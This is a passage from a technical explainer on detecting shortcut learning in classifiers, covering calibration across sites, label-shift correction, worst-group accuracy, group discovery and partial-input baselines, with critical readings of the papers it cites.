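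Bihani and Rayz base their conclusion on the F1 score divided by the share of shortcut-based answers. This ratio falls when a model uses more shortcuts, but also when it is bad at the task. On irony, BERT and RoBERTa have the lowest ECE, but their F1 scores work out to about 0.39 and 0.34, against 0.58 to 0.65 for the other three models. BERT and RoBERTa may look well calibrated because they barely learned the task and had suitably low confidence.

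DeBERTa's results on film reviews are hard to explain. Its F1 works out at 0.95, yet its ECE is 0.47. When a model chooses the more probable of two answers, its confidence can't fall below 0.5, so an ECE this large would require confidence near 0.5 on almost every answer. The calculation may have used the probability of "positive" instead of the probability of the chosen answer, which would make every confident "negative" look like a large error.

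Still, the news results show that a model can have a low ECE while relying heavily on keywords. DeBERTa reached an F1 of 0.95 and an ECE of 0.01, but 96.5% of its answers rested on a few strongly associated words. Such words sometimes caused errors, as when one model classified a story about American diplomacy towards "oil-rich Venezuela" as business. The experiment doesn't show how badly those keywords would fail elsewhere.

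### When calibration fails without a shortcut

A model can also lose its calibration at a new hospital without relying on any spurious feature. Suppose the shadow-only model moves to a hospital where 20% of patients have the disease instead of 50%. Of every 100 patients, 20 are sick and 16 of them show the shadow. Of the 80 healthy patients, 16 show it too. The model gives each of these 32 patients a 0.80 probability of disease, but only half of them have it.

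The ECE of the top answer does not show this at all. For the other 68 patients, the model says "healthy" with 0.80 confidence and is correct for 64 of them, or 94%. Over all 100 patients, it is correct 80 times at a confidence of 0.80, so the two calibration errors cancel. The tester has to compare the stated probability of disease with the frequency of disease, or draw separate diagrams for the two answers.

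In this kind of change, called label shift, the answers become more or less common while the inputs belonging to each answer stay the same. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) express the contrast as probabilities in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*. Under label shift, p(answer) changes. With a spurious feature, p(spurious feature | answer) changes, while p(core features | answer) stays the same.

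Label shift has an exact correction. If π is the share of positives in the data on which the model was calibrated and π′ is the share at the new site, then

log( p′ / (1 − p′) ) = log( p / (1 − p) ) + log( π′ / (1 − π′) ) − log( π / (1 − π) )

In the example, the shift multiplies the odds of disease by 0.25, which gives the correct probability for patients with and without the shadow. For a patient with the shadow, the odds fall from 4:1 to 1:1, so the probability falls from 0.80 to 0.50. For a patient without it, the probability falls from 0.20 to 0.059.

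The same correction does not fix the mark-only model. At the new hospital the mark carries no information, so 20% of patients have the disease with or without it. The correction lowers the model's 0.95 to 0.826 and its 0.05 to 0.013, but both should be 0.20. If the share of sick patients had stayed at 50%, the correction would have left the outputs at 0.95 and 0.05.

A shortcut can also make the estimate of π′ wrong. Without new labels, a tester can estimate π′ from how often the model predicts disease at the new hospital. The shadow-only model predicts it for 32% of patients, and solving 0.8π′ + 0.2(1 − π′) = 0.32 gives the true value of 0.20. The mark-only model predicts disease for half the patients, so the tester estimates π′ as 0.50 and makes no correction.

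Labelled cases from both hospitals help tell the two problems apart. Under pure label shift, the model's answers for sick patients have the same distribution at both hospitals, and so do its answers for healthy patients. The shadow-only model recognises 80% of sick patients at both hospitals, while the mark-only model recognises 95% at the first and 50% at the second. A difference like this rules out pure label shift, but it doesn't prove a shortcut, because patients at the second hospital may be at an earlier stage of the disease and harder to diagnose.

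### One set of probabilities for many users

The problem is especially pressing for a model like Jev, which many customers use on data that its developer never sees. Molas (2026) argues in *Jev can't be calibrated* that no training method can solve it. Two companies may define spam the same way but receive different mail. Jev returns the same probability for the same email and question, whichever company submits them, so its probabilities may match the frequencies at one company and not at the other. For example, suppose that at a company where half of all mail is spam, 70% of emails that score 0.70 are spam. By the formula above, only 21% of emails with that score would be spam at a company where a tenth of all mail is spam.

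Molas is right that in practice each user has to check, though the title goes slightly too far as a statement of logic. A model would be calibrated on any mixture of emails if it gave every email its exact probability of being spam, and that probability was the same at both companies. But real models give the same probability to emails whose true chances of being spam differ, and a company may receive mostly the likelier or mostly the less likely ones.

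Molas adds that different data can't be the whole explanation, because in a test a user posted online, Jev gave a fair coin a 0.92 probability of heads.

His advice is to treat Jev's outputs as scores that rank cases well, and to recalibrate them on a few hundred labelled examples with Platt scaling. This method takes the log-odds s of the model's probability and fits two numbers, a and b:

p′ = 1 / (1 + e^−(a·s + b))

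Changing only b is the label-shift correction, and changing only a is temperature scaling, with a = 1/T. A few hundred examples are enough to fit both a and b, but checking the result takes more. With 150 held-out answers spread evenly over ten bins, chance alone produces an average gap of about 0.08 between predicted probability and observed frequency in a bin at 0.8.

Recalibration also can't restore information lost from the model's scores. At the new hospital, the best it can do for the mark-only model is to replace every answer with 0.50, which makes the model calibrated but useless. The model that uses both features remains somewhat useful, because it is right 80% of the time when the features agree. When they conflict, the best correction that keeps the scores in order is again 0.50. Its overall accuracy would be 65%, compared with 80% for the shadow-only model, which needed no correction.

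### What calibration at several sites can prove

In the two-hospital example, the shadow-only model stood out because it was calibrated at both sites. Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021) developed this idea into a general test in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*. They call a classifier invariant if patients who get the same output, such as 0.9, are equally likely to be ill at every hospital. A classifier that is calibrated at every site is invariant by definition. Conversely, a single recalibration function can make any invariant yes/no classifier calibrated at all the training sites without increasing its squared error at any of them.

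Invariance at the sites a tester has seen does not guarantee invariance at others. Wald and colleagues prove that it does under the following assumptions:

- The model is linear: it adds up weighted features and converts the sum into a probability.
- Among cases with the same answer, the features follow a normal distribution. The core features have the same distribution at every site, and the spurious ones may vary.
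- The share of positive answers is the same everywhere, and no hidden variables are at work.
- The tester has unlimited data from more than 2d sites, where d is the number of spurious features, and the sites don't differ in some specially arranged way.

Under these conditions, a model that is calibrated at all the sites gives every spurious feature a weight of zero. It is then calibrated at any new site of the same kind.

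The proof works by counting equations. Under these assumptions, how strongly a score predicts the answer depends on the difference between the average scores for the two answers, divided by the variance of the score. Calibration at every site requires this ratio to be the same at every site. If the model gives weight to spurious features, the ratio usually changes from site to site. Some choices of weights can keep it constant over a few sites, but each additional site adds an equation that the weights must satisfy. With more than 2d sites, no non-zero weights on the spurious features satisfy all the equations, except in cases with probability zero.

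The number of sites needed is a serious restriction. With ten spurious features, the theory requires 21 hospitals, or 12 in a simpler version where the features are uncorrelated and equally noisy at each hospital. Nobody knows how many spurious features a real X-ray contains. Wald and colleagues say they regard the theory more as motivation than as full justification for using the method on real models, which are rarely linear.

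The assumption about the share of positives matters just as much. Wald and colleagues suggest suspecting a spurious correlation if, among patients the model scores at 0.9, 85% are ill at one hospital and 95% at another. But a model without any shortcut, trained on data where half of the patients are ill, would produce the same figures at hospitals where 39% and 68% of patients are ill. The tester should apply the label-shift correction at each site before looking for differences.

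The tester still has to check accuracy, because a model that always answers 0.50 is also calibrated at both hospitals in the example. Only that model and the shadow-only model are calibrated at both. Wald and colleagues find the same two solutions in a similar example with the shape and colour of digits, where a practical version of invariant risk minimization, an earlier training method, produces a rule that still uses colour. They therefore propose setting a minimum accuracy and choosing, among the models that reach it, the one with the lowest average ECE over the training sites.

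They tested this idea on 300 models that classify coloured digits. Models with lower average ECE at the training sites tended to be more accurate on new data in which the link between digit and colour was reversed (correlation −0.92). The relationship is strong, but the dataset was built around a single spurious feature.

The results on more realistic data are encouraging but harder to interpret. In one task, models had to recognise tumour tissue in images from a hospital that was not in the training data. Accuracy was 66.7% after ordinary training and 75.8% after further training with a penalty for miscalibration at each site. Both figures are averages of four runs, with standard deviations of 14.4 and 4.9 points respectively. Recalibrating the original model without retraining it gave 71.2%, whether the method pooled the sites or protected the worst one, so that part of the gain did not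 depend on dividing the data by site. In a yes/no task, this kind of recalibration only moves the cut-off and does not change how the model uses features.

Dividing by site mattered more for classifying land use from satellite images. Accuracy in the worst unseen region was 32.6% with ordinary training, 33.1% after pooled recalibration, 37.2% after recalibration that protected the worst site, and 44.2% with the training penalty.

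### Multicalibration

A site is only one way to divide data. A hospital may also want its probabilities to be right for women over 60, or for patients with implants. Multicalibration requires calibration within every group on a chosen list. For a group A and any stated probability p,

P(positive | stated probability = p, case in A) = p

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced the idea in 2018 as a fairness requirement. *FAIRM* (2024) treats both groups and sites as "environments" in which a model's errors should be comparable, which connects the idea to the search for features that work at every site.

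Calibration by group can conflict with calibration by site, though. At the training hospital in the example, the shadow-only model gives every patient with a shadow a 0.80 probability of disease. Of these patients, 98.7% have the disease if their scanner mark also points to it, but only 17.4% do if the mark points the other way. So if the list of groups includes "patients with the mark", the shadow-only model fails, and a model can pass only by using the mark. Multicalibration on data from a single site can therefore push a model towards a shortcut. A failure in a group defined by a suspicious feature shows that the feature is informative at that site, and the tester needs a second site to find out whether it is informative elsewhere.

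The requirement also takes a lot of data to check. If 10,000 answers fall evenly into 20 groups with 10 bins each, every bin holds 50 answers. Chance alone then produces an average gap of about 0.045 in a bin at 0.8 confidence, and some of the 200 bins will have much larger gaps. A tester who searches through many groups has to allow for this, for instance by computing a null ECE for each group and requiring stronger evidence for each failure.

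### Accuracy in the worst group

Worst-group accuracy, the most common measure in research on shortcuts, is a model's accuracy on the group where it is most often wrong. It does not take the model's confidence into account. Ye and colleagues define a group as a combination of an answer and a value of the spurious feature, so two answers and two kinds of background give four groups.

In the hospital example, patients fall into four groups, according to whether they have the disease and whether the mark is present. The shadow-only model is right 80% of the time in every group. The mark-only model and the model that uses both features are always wrong in the two groups where the mark indicates the wrong diagnosis, because their predictions always follow the mark. This comparison reveals their reliance on the mark using only data from the training hospital, as long as someone has recorded whether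 the mark is present. But these two groups contain only 5% of the patients, so a test set of 1,000 cases would have just 25 in each.

The photographs of waterbirds and landbirds introduced earlier are the standard benchmark. The training set contains 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land, according to *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026). In a second benchmark, CelebA, the task is to identify celebrities' hair colour, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs show blond men. The table compares ordinary training with methods designed to help the worst-performing group. Most of its figures come from earlier papers.

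| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds: worst group | Waterbirds: average | CelebA: worst group | CelebA: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 63.3% | 97.3% | 40.3% | 95.7% |
| GEORGE | None | 76.2% | 95.7% | 53.7% | 94.6% |
| ExMap | None | 92.5% | 96.0% | 84.4% | 91.8% |
| Neural classification trees | None | 88.0% | 92.8% | 86.1% | 88.4% |
| Just Train Twice | For tuning | 86.7% | 93.3% | 81.1% | 88.0% |
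| Group DRO | For training and tuning | 90.7% | 92.7% | 89.3% | 92.8% |

Group DRO trains the model to reduce the loss on whichever group is doing worst. It closes most of the gap on both benchmarks but lowers average accuracy by three to five points. Results are worse on chest X-rays, where *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) lists accuracies of 74.5% for the worst group and 78.9% on average, even with group labels.

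A method labelled "None" in such comparisons may still have relied on group labels. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) chooses the final version of every model by worst-group accuracy, even for methods that train without group labels. This is fair to the competing methods, but someone who has no group labels can't choose this way and may end up with a worse model. Garg and colleagues avoid the problem for their own method by choosing its settings with groups that the method finds itself.

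Low accuracy in a group is not proof of a shortcut either. In one benchmark that Garg and colleagues use, the worst group is the digit 8, which is rare in the training data. A model may also do badly on a group because the images in it are blurred. Worst-group accuracy shows where a model fails, but the tester still has to find out why.

### Finding groups that nobody has labelled

Usually nobody has recorded the spurious feature, often because nobody has thought of it. One way to find the groups is to look at the model's errors. In the hospital example, the mark-only model misclassifies 5% of patients at the training hospital, and the mark is misleading in every one of those cases. A person who compared these X-rays with the rest might well notice the mark.

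The method of Garg and colleagues, neural classification trees, automates this. It trains a model, divides the examples of each class into those it got right ("easy") and those it got wrong ("hard"), then trains further with the two parts as separate categories. They also calculate how well this should work. Let ρ be the share of examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label, and ε the share in which the early model's answer departs from the spurious feature. The share of the errors that comes from the minority groups, where feature and label disagree, is

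(1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / ( ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ) )

With ρ = 0.95 and ε = 0.02, minority groups make up 72% of the errors but only 5% of the data. If the model departs from the spurious feature in 20% of cases instead of 2%, their share of the errors drops to 17%, and at 50% it is 5%, the same as in the data. Searching among errors for minority cases therefore works best for models that rely almost entirely on a shortcut, and poorly for those that mix a shortcut with core features.

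In their experiments, the "hard" category included 82% of the landbirds on water, 74% of the waterbirds on land and 73% of the blond men. In photographs of skin lesions, where coloured patches appear mostly next to harmless lesions, it included only 47% of the harmless lesions without a patch.

These figures measure how much of the minority the method finds, but not how much of the resulting group belongs to the minority. The "easy" category kept 74% of the blond women, so up to 26% could have been put in the "hard" category with the men. In the training set, the "hard" category would then contain up to about 5,900 women and about 1,000 men. Garg and colleagues mention this risk for data with very unequal groups.

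Researchers have not settled on a way to score methods that discover groups of errors. *CB-SLICE* (2026) defines Precision@10 by taking the ten most typical members of each discovered group and counting how many belong to the true group that matches it best. A method can therefore score perfectly even if the rest of the group is badly mixed. The largest public benchmark has 886 test settings, and *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) usually ranks its own method first on it, followed by Domino, Spotlight and PlaneSpot. The benchmark's groups were built from two image collections, so the true groups are known, but *HiBug2* (2025) points out that they aren't known for real data. *HiBug2* also found that repairing one group of errors improved accuracy on overlapping groups, so a list of ten groups doesn't necessarily mean ten separate faults.

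Automatically found groups can also mislead people choosing a model. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) took group labels from SpRAy, a method that clusters maps of which pixels influenced each answer. On the Follicles dataset, accuracy on these groups had no meaningful relation to accuracy on the true groups, and choosing a model by its accuracy on the SpRAy groups was about as good as choosing at random. The study suggests that SpRAy may have picked up a different spurious correlation from the one being tested.

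The most detailed trial on medical data is *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026). Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues trained a model to recognise an enlarged heart on chest X-rays and tested it on 22,281 images. They clustered the images into 15 groups, using a general description from a separate image model and the tested model's own output. Accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 across these groups, and from 0.80 to 0.94 across groups based on recorded information, such as age, sex, other diseases and the direction of the X-ray. They conclude that finding groups this way reveals larger gaps than the usual analysis.

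The most extreme group is weaker evidence for this conclusion than it seems. The model said "enlarged" for nearly every image in it, so the accuracy of 0.61 is essentially the share of those positive answers that were right. The model's overall figures imply that about 58% of all its positive answers are right. Any set of images that the model called positive would therefore have about the same low accuracy, and the clustering helped create such a set by using the model's output. The next lowest accuracies are 0.76 and 0.77, not far below the 0.80 in the worst of the recorded groups. Differences in how common the condition is, from 8% to 61% of a group, explain part of the remaining range.

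Another, more informative group included many X-rays showing pacemakers, which the dataset's standard records don't list. Bissoto and colleagues suspect that the model relied on them. They retrained it with Group DRO, using only membership of this group as a label. Balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on positive and negative cases) rose from 70.0% to 73.2% on images for which the presence of a pacemaker was known. There were only 200 such images, so the improvement could be due to chance.

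Bissoto and colleagues also tested the method on artefacts they had added themselves. They put a hospital tag and bright vertical lines on the X-rays, mostly on those with the condition. Without any information about these artefacts, the method found the groups of images with the tag, the lines, both or neither. The artefacts were deliberately strong, so the test gives little evidence about whether the method would find weaker ones. The groups also depended on the image model used. Four of the 15 groups were associated with lung diseases when the model was trained on medical images, but none were when it was a general one.

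Some groups remained unexplained even with more than 80 recorded properties to compare. Two groups of X-rays with support devices had similar descriptions, but the model detected 39% of the enlarged hearts in one and 15% in the other. Bissoto and colleagues recommend that a specialist look through such images for a common property. If the specialist finds none, they suggest having a person review new cases from the group, which a hospital can do without knowing the cause.

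## Withholding the evidence the answer should depend on

Comparing sites or groups requires data or labels that a tester may not have, but a partial-input test can use the original test set. The tester withholds the part of the input that should decide the answer, such as the X-ray in a question about an X-ray, and counts how often the model is still right. If the model scores well above what it would score by always giving the same answer, the remaining input reveals some of the answers.

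### How to run the test

The tester withholds the part of the input that contains the core features. In a multiple-choice exam, that part is the question, which leaves only the options. A model that sorts support tickets has the same options for every ticket, so the options can't reveal the right answer for a particular one. In that case, the tester would remove the customer's message and keep details such as the sender and the time.

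The tester can then train a new model on the partial inputs or give them to the model under test. A new model usually scores higher, because it can learn whatever cues are left. *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* (2019), about a system that answers school science questions, reports that a model given only the answer options scored 38% when retrained on them and 35% without retraining.

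The format should stay as close to the original as possible, because a model may react to the fact that something is missing. *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* (2025) replaces each image with a blank placeholder and leaves the text unchanged. A stranger replacement can cause refusals. When *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) replaced every X-ray with a photograph of a cat, Gemma-4-26B replied 1,562 times that it could not answer because there was no chest. Refusing is sensible, but accuracy then no longer measures the model's use of cues, so refusals need a separate count. In *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025), GPT-4o scored 3.4% on questions without their images, below the 20% expected from random guessing, because it often refused.

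The wording of the prompt also affects how well a model does without the evidence. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.1 questions without their images, once with no comment and once with a note that the image was missing and the model should guess. The note lowered accuracy on all three benchmarks they tried. On the one that covers 30 academic subjects, the model did worse with the note in 23 subjects and better in 5. Asadi and colleagues think the model relies more on hidden patterns in a benchmark when it isn't told the image is missing, though they call this explanation inferential. Many benchmark designers use the "guess" wording to find questions that don't need the image, so they probably miss some.

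### Why the baseline is the most common answer

The right comparison for a model's score is the score it would get by always giving the most common answer. If 70% of the X-rays in a yes/no test show no fracture, a model that always answers "no" scores 70%. Compared with a coin toss, that model would seem to have found a cue that raised its score by 20 points.

Defaults of this kind are common in medical models. In the chest X-ray study, when the multimodal models that normally use the image were given a noise image or the cat, they said "No" whenever they answered a question about a finding. They kept 25% to 41% of their correct answers this way, without using information in the question. Mistral-Small-4-119B kept 86% of its correct answers with no image while saying "Yes" only 1.6% of the time, so most of its correct answers with the image must also have been "No". *RadImageNet-VQA* (2025)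 found that MedGemma-4B almost always chose "no pathology seen" when the image was missing, which gave it very high accuracy on normal scans and very low accuracy on abnormal ones.

A model that falls back on a default can also score below chance. Two small models in *LiteMedCoT-VL* (2026) scored 21.9% on four-option questions without images, apparently because they kept choosing the same answer position.

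### Comparing item by item

Suppose a model answers 100 four-option questions and gets 80 right when it sees the question and options, but 45 right when it sees only the options. To find out how many items it got right both ways, the tester has to compare the two answers to each item. This overlap can't exceed 45, and it must be at least 25 because the model missed only 20 items when it saw the question. If the overlap is 40, the results are as follows.

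| | Right from options alone | Wrong from options alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right with the question** | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| **Wrong with the question** | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| **Total** | 45 | 55 | 100 |

Of the 55 items that the options did not give away, the model got 40 right (73%). It would have got 35 right (64%) if the overlap were 45, and all 55 right if the overlap were 25.

Some of the 45 successes are luck. If the options alone reveal the answer to k items and the model guesses among four options on the rest, then k + (100 − k)/4 = 45, so k is about 27 and the other 18 successes are lucky guesses. These don't bias the 73% as long as the items guessed correctly are no easier than the items guessed wrongly. If the model gets all 27 revealed items right when it sees the question, it gets 53 of the other 73 right, which is also 73%.

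*JMed48k* (2026) applies the same four-way table to Japanese medical licensing exams, with and without images, and warns that the difference between the two accuracies can hide how many answers changed between right and wrong. In the example, the difference is 35 points, from 40 items gained and 5 lost, but 55 gained and 20 lost would give the same difference. Losses matter because they show that the evidence sometimes leads the model to a wrong answer, or that its answers are unstable.

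### Hypotheses without premises

The test became well known through natural language inference, in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. On SNLI, a dataset of 570,000 pairs, it scored 67.0%, compared with 34.3% for always giving the most common answer. On MultiNLI, a more varied dataset, it scored about 53%, against a baseline of 35%.

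The cues came from how the data were made. Crowd workers saw an image caption as the premise and wrote one hypothesis for each answer. To contradict a caption, they often added "nobody" or "no", or wrote that someone was sleeping. "Cat" was a sign of contradiction, probably because so many captions described dogs. To make a hypothesis neutral, workers tended to add a purpose or cause, which made it longer. The instructions may have contributed, because their example of an entailed sentence was "There are animals outdoors", and both "animal" and "outdoors" became signs of entailment.

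In the same year, Poliak and colleagues found that a hypothesis-only model did better than always guessing the most common answer on six of ten inference datasets, according to *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019).

### Options without questions

Modern language models can do something similar without training on the partial inputs. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave four open models only the answer options of multiple-choice questions, after a few solved examples that also lacked the question. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the models did significantly better than they would have by always choosing the most common answer. The largest lead was 33 points, for Llama 2 on the commonsense test HellaSwag. People wrote HellaSwag's correct answers and a model wrote the wrong ones, so Llama 2 may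 be able to tell them apart by style alone.

In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) repeated the test with 12 newer models, with and without written reasoning. On ARC, a set of school science questions where random guessing gives 25%, GPT-4.1 got 49.1% right from the options alone when it answered at once and 51.8% when it reasoned first. GPT-5 Mini got 46.4% and 52.9%. Most of this ability therefore doesn't depend on written reasoning.

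Their results on graduate-level questions are more worrying for fast judgements. Three models, including GPT-5 Mini, scored about the same with and without the question when they answered immediately, and the gap widened noticeably when they reasoned. The similar scores alone don't prove that the fast answers ignored the question, because a model can reach the same total by getting different items right.

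### Questions without images

Asadi and colleagues ran four leading models of late 2025 (GPT-5.1, Gemini-2.5-Pro, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) on six image and video benchmarks without the images. The models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. All of them reasoned before answering, so these figures are indirect evidence about fast judgements. In a separate test of 200 questions about images that didn't exist, the models described the missing image in confident detail more than 60% of the time on average.

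The 70% to 80% figure overstates how much the text reveals about the answers, because Asadi and colleagues divide the accuracy without images by the accuracy with them and don't first subtract what guessing would score. On MicroVQA, a set of five-option questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1 got 43.8% right without images and 61.5% with them, so it kept 71% of its accuracy. Subtracting 20 points from each score for guessing lowers that to 57%. The problem is worse for yes/no questions, where random guessing would score 50%, which is 62.5% of an accuracy of 80%.

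They trained a small text-only model (3 billion parameters) on the questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, without the images. On held-out questions, it beat every leading model they compared it with, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

Asadi and colleagues also propose a repair called B-Clean, which removes every question that any of the compared models answered correctly without the image. This removed 74% to 77% of the questions in three benchmarks. Chance accounts for much of this, since three models guessing independently among five options would remove 49%. After the cleaning, GPT-5.1's accuracy on MicroVQA fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, which is lower than random guessing. This can happen because the cleaning keeps only questions that GPT-5.1 got wrong without the image, so repeating those answers would score zero. The researchers therefore advise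 against reading the cleaned scores as absolute measures.

### An artefact in the data does not prove a shortcut in the model

A high partial-input score is evidence that the dataset contains cues to the answer, but it doesn't establish that a particular model relies on them when it has the whole input. For example, the text-only X-ray model scored higher on ReXVQA than the leading models did even with the images. Its score proves that the text contains very strong cues, but the leading models can't have been using them fully, or they would have scored at least as high.

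Gururangan and colleagues drew both conclusions. They split the test data into "easy" pairs, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" pairs, which it got wrong. The best of three full models scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones, and they inferred that such models rely heavily on artefacts. But the hypothesis-only classifier gets every hard pair wrong by definition, so a model that scored 72.7% on them must have used something else. The easy pairs may also be easy for a reader who uses both sentences.

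In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested whether models ignore the premise when they could often answer from the hypothesis alone. They trained the language model RoBERTa on SNLI, where it scored 70% when given only the hypothesis and 91% when given both sentences. Then they selected pairs likely to contain artefacts, kept the hypothesis and rewrote the premise so that the right answer changed. For example, "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" is false if the premise puts her in a green field and true if it puts her in the Sahara. A model that ignored the premise would keep its old answer and usually be wrong.

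RoBERTa answered an average of 73% of the rewritten SNLI pairs correctly. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a strong partial-input score shows only that a model might be ignoring the rest of the input. Their title is slightly stronger than the results support. They say accuracy was consistently above 70%, but it was 42% on the 50 pairs where the answer changed from neutral to entailment.

Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues automated the check in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023). They replace the premise with one from a random other pair, which should make the answer "neutral", and count how often a model abandons its earlier "entailment" or "contradiction". On MultiNLI, the models changed their answer in only 47% to 82% of cases. On SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the passage, they changed it in about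 98% or more. Models trained on partial inputs did far better than the baseline on both datasets, so a strong partial-input score accompanied a shortcut on MultiNLI but not on SQuAD2.0.

The two studies' findings are closer than their wording suggests. The same version of RoBERTa gave the right new answer for 73% of the rewritten SNLI pairs and changed its answer for 73% of the swapped MultiNLI pairs. The measures differ, but both results are consistent with RoBERTa usually using the premise and not using it in up to about a quarter of these cases.

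Elazar and colleagues also show that ordinary accuracy reveals little about whether a model's answers depend on the evidence. When they added swapped pairs to T5-large's training data, the share of answers that changed rose from 71.5% to 99.7%, while accuracy on the normal test stayed at 89.3%. Swapped pairs need a manual check before use, though. In SNLI, two random captions may both mention "a man", and readers then assume he is the same man. Elazar and colleagues found that "neutral" was the right answer for only 70% of the swapped SNLI pairs they inspected, so they left that dataset out.

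*Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?* (Balepur and Rudinger, 2024) tests models on 820 multiple-choice questions arranged in pairs. Both questions in a pair have the same two options but different right answers, so a model that uses only the options can't score above 50%. Twelve models ranked in nearly the same order on these questions as on the original ones (a rank correlation of about 0.9, where 1 means identical order). Balepur and Rudinger take this as evidence that no model's rank is due to the options. But the ranking would also stay the same if all twelve relied on the options to a similar degree. Each model's accuracy on the paired questions is better evidence of whether it uses the question.

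Image models pose the same problem. *Mirage Probes* (2026) notes that an answer given with the image doesn't show whether the model relied on the text, so it compares answers with and without the image as an approximation. Matching answers are weak evidence of a shortcut, because the image and the text may both point to the right answer. *MedQA-MM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines several checks on six sets of medical image questions. It withholds inputs and also repairs suspicious cues in a question while keeping its medical content and correct answer, so that a change in the model's answers can be traced to the cue.

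### When a model works out the missing question

A model that does well when it sees only the answer options may still be using skills the exam is meant to test. If the options are four planets, a knowledgeable student can guess roughly what the question was and rule out some answers.

Balepur and colleagues (2024) first looked for other explanations. They tested for memorization by giving models the question with empty options, or with the correct answer repeated four times, so that only a model that remembered the right letter could succeed. Scores exceeded the baseline only once, and barely. Models also usually did worse when they judged each option separately than when they saw all the options together, which suggests that they compare options with one another.

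Finally, they asked models to guess the missing question and then answer it. They examined 43 ARC cases in which Llama 2 answered correctly this way and its guessed question made sense with the options. In 42% of these, the guessed question had the same meaning as the original. The models in the 2025 study did better. When they guessed an ARC question and answered correctly, their guess matched the original 83% of the time, compared with 9% when they answered wrongly.

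These later figures come from the models' written reasoning, which may not reflect how they reached the answer. The reasoning passed three checks, such as whether the model mentioned a duplicated option or changed its answer because of it, but Balepur and colleagues treat it only as soft evidence. They also can't rule out that the models had seen the questions in training. This method can't be used on a fast judgement, because there is no written reasoning to inspect.

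Some of the reasoning was plainly a shortcut. For a question about demonstrating an exothermic reaction, the researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only the answer options: car engine, refrigerator, frying pan and glass bottle. It chose the car engine, the correct answer, because the others belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also a correct answer, the model picked the glass bottle as the odd one out.

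Whether it is legitimate for a model to infer the question from the answer options depends on what the score is for. The inference takes real knowledge, so it isn't good evidence that the model is ignorant. But it works because an examiner chose the options to fit one question. A doctor who asks what is wrong with a patient doesn't supply such options, so part of the exam score won't carry over to that use.

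### What a low score leaves open

A low score on partial input doesn't rule out a shortcut in the part the tester withheld. In the two-hospital example, the scanner mark is on the X-ray, so withholding the X-ray removes both the mark and the shadow on the lung. A model that relies only on the mark then drops to chance, as does a model that relies on the shadow. To find this shortcut, the tester has to cover the lungs and leave the rest of the image visible.

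The cue may also be a relation between the two parts. A model that answers "entailment" whenever the premise and hypothesis share many words cannot use that cue when given only the hypothesis. It would also do well on the swap test of Elazar and colleagues, because two random sentences rarely share many words.

The tested model may also have missed the cues. *RadImageNet-VQA* reports text-only accuracy close to chance for models including GPT-5, which is good evidence that those models find few useful cues in its questions. A model trained on the text of the questions might find more, as the small text-only model did on ReXVQA.

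A large drop in accuracy doesn't show that the model uses the withheld evidence well, either. *LiteMedCoT-VL* reports that Qwen3-VL-2B's accuracy fell from 48.7% to 32.9% without images, and treats this as confirmation that the model uses them. It probably does to some extent, but a missing image can also disrupt a model that was mainly using the text. *JMed48k* found that models built for medicine changed their answers when the images were removed, yet scored no better than chance on questions where the answer options appear only inside the image.

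## Editing the input: what should and should not change the answer

A partial-input test removes a large part of the input, so any cue in that part disappears along with the core feature. A paired edit changes one detail and leaves the rest unchanged. The tester gives the model both versions and compares the answers, much as Pfungst changed one condition at a time to find out what the horse Hans was responding to.

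### Three kinds of edit

Suppose a model assigns priorities to support tickets. The right priority depends on how serious the problem is, whether the customer is angry, and which service tier they pay for.

| Kind of edit | Example | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Should not change the answer | Reword the question or reorder the options | Same priority |
| Should change the answer | Replace the tier "enterprise" with "free" | Lower priority |
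| Sets a suspected cue against the core feature | Add "URGENT" to a routine request for an invoice | Priority that follows the facts, not the word |

A tester needs edits that should change the answer as well as edits that should not, because a model that gives every ticket the same answer would pass a test made only of the second kind. Edits to the deciding fact may also be the harder test. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) found that language agents (models that search for information in several steps) kept an answer after irrelevant insertions more reliably than they changed it after a premise changed.

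The tester should record probabilities as well as answers. In the two-hospital example, the model that uses both the scanner mark and the shadow on the lung always gives the answer that matches the mark. If a tester removes the shadow from an X-ray whose mark points to disease, the model still answers "disease", but its probability falls from 0.987 to 0.826. A tester who compared only the answers would wrongly conclude that the model does not use the shadow. Changing the mark instead reverses the answer, which shows that the model relies on the shortcut.

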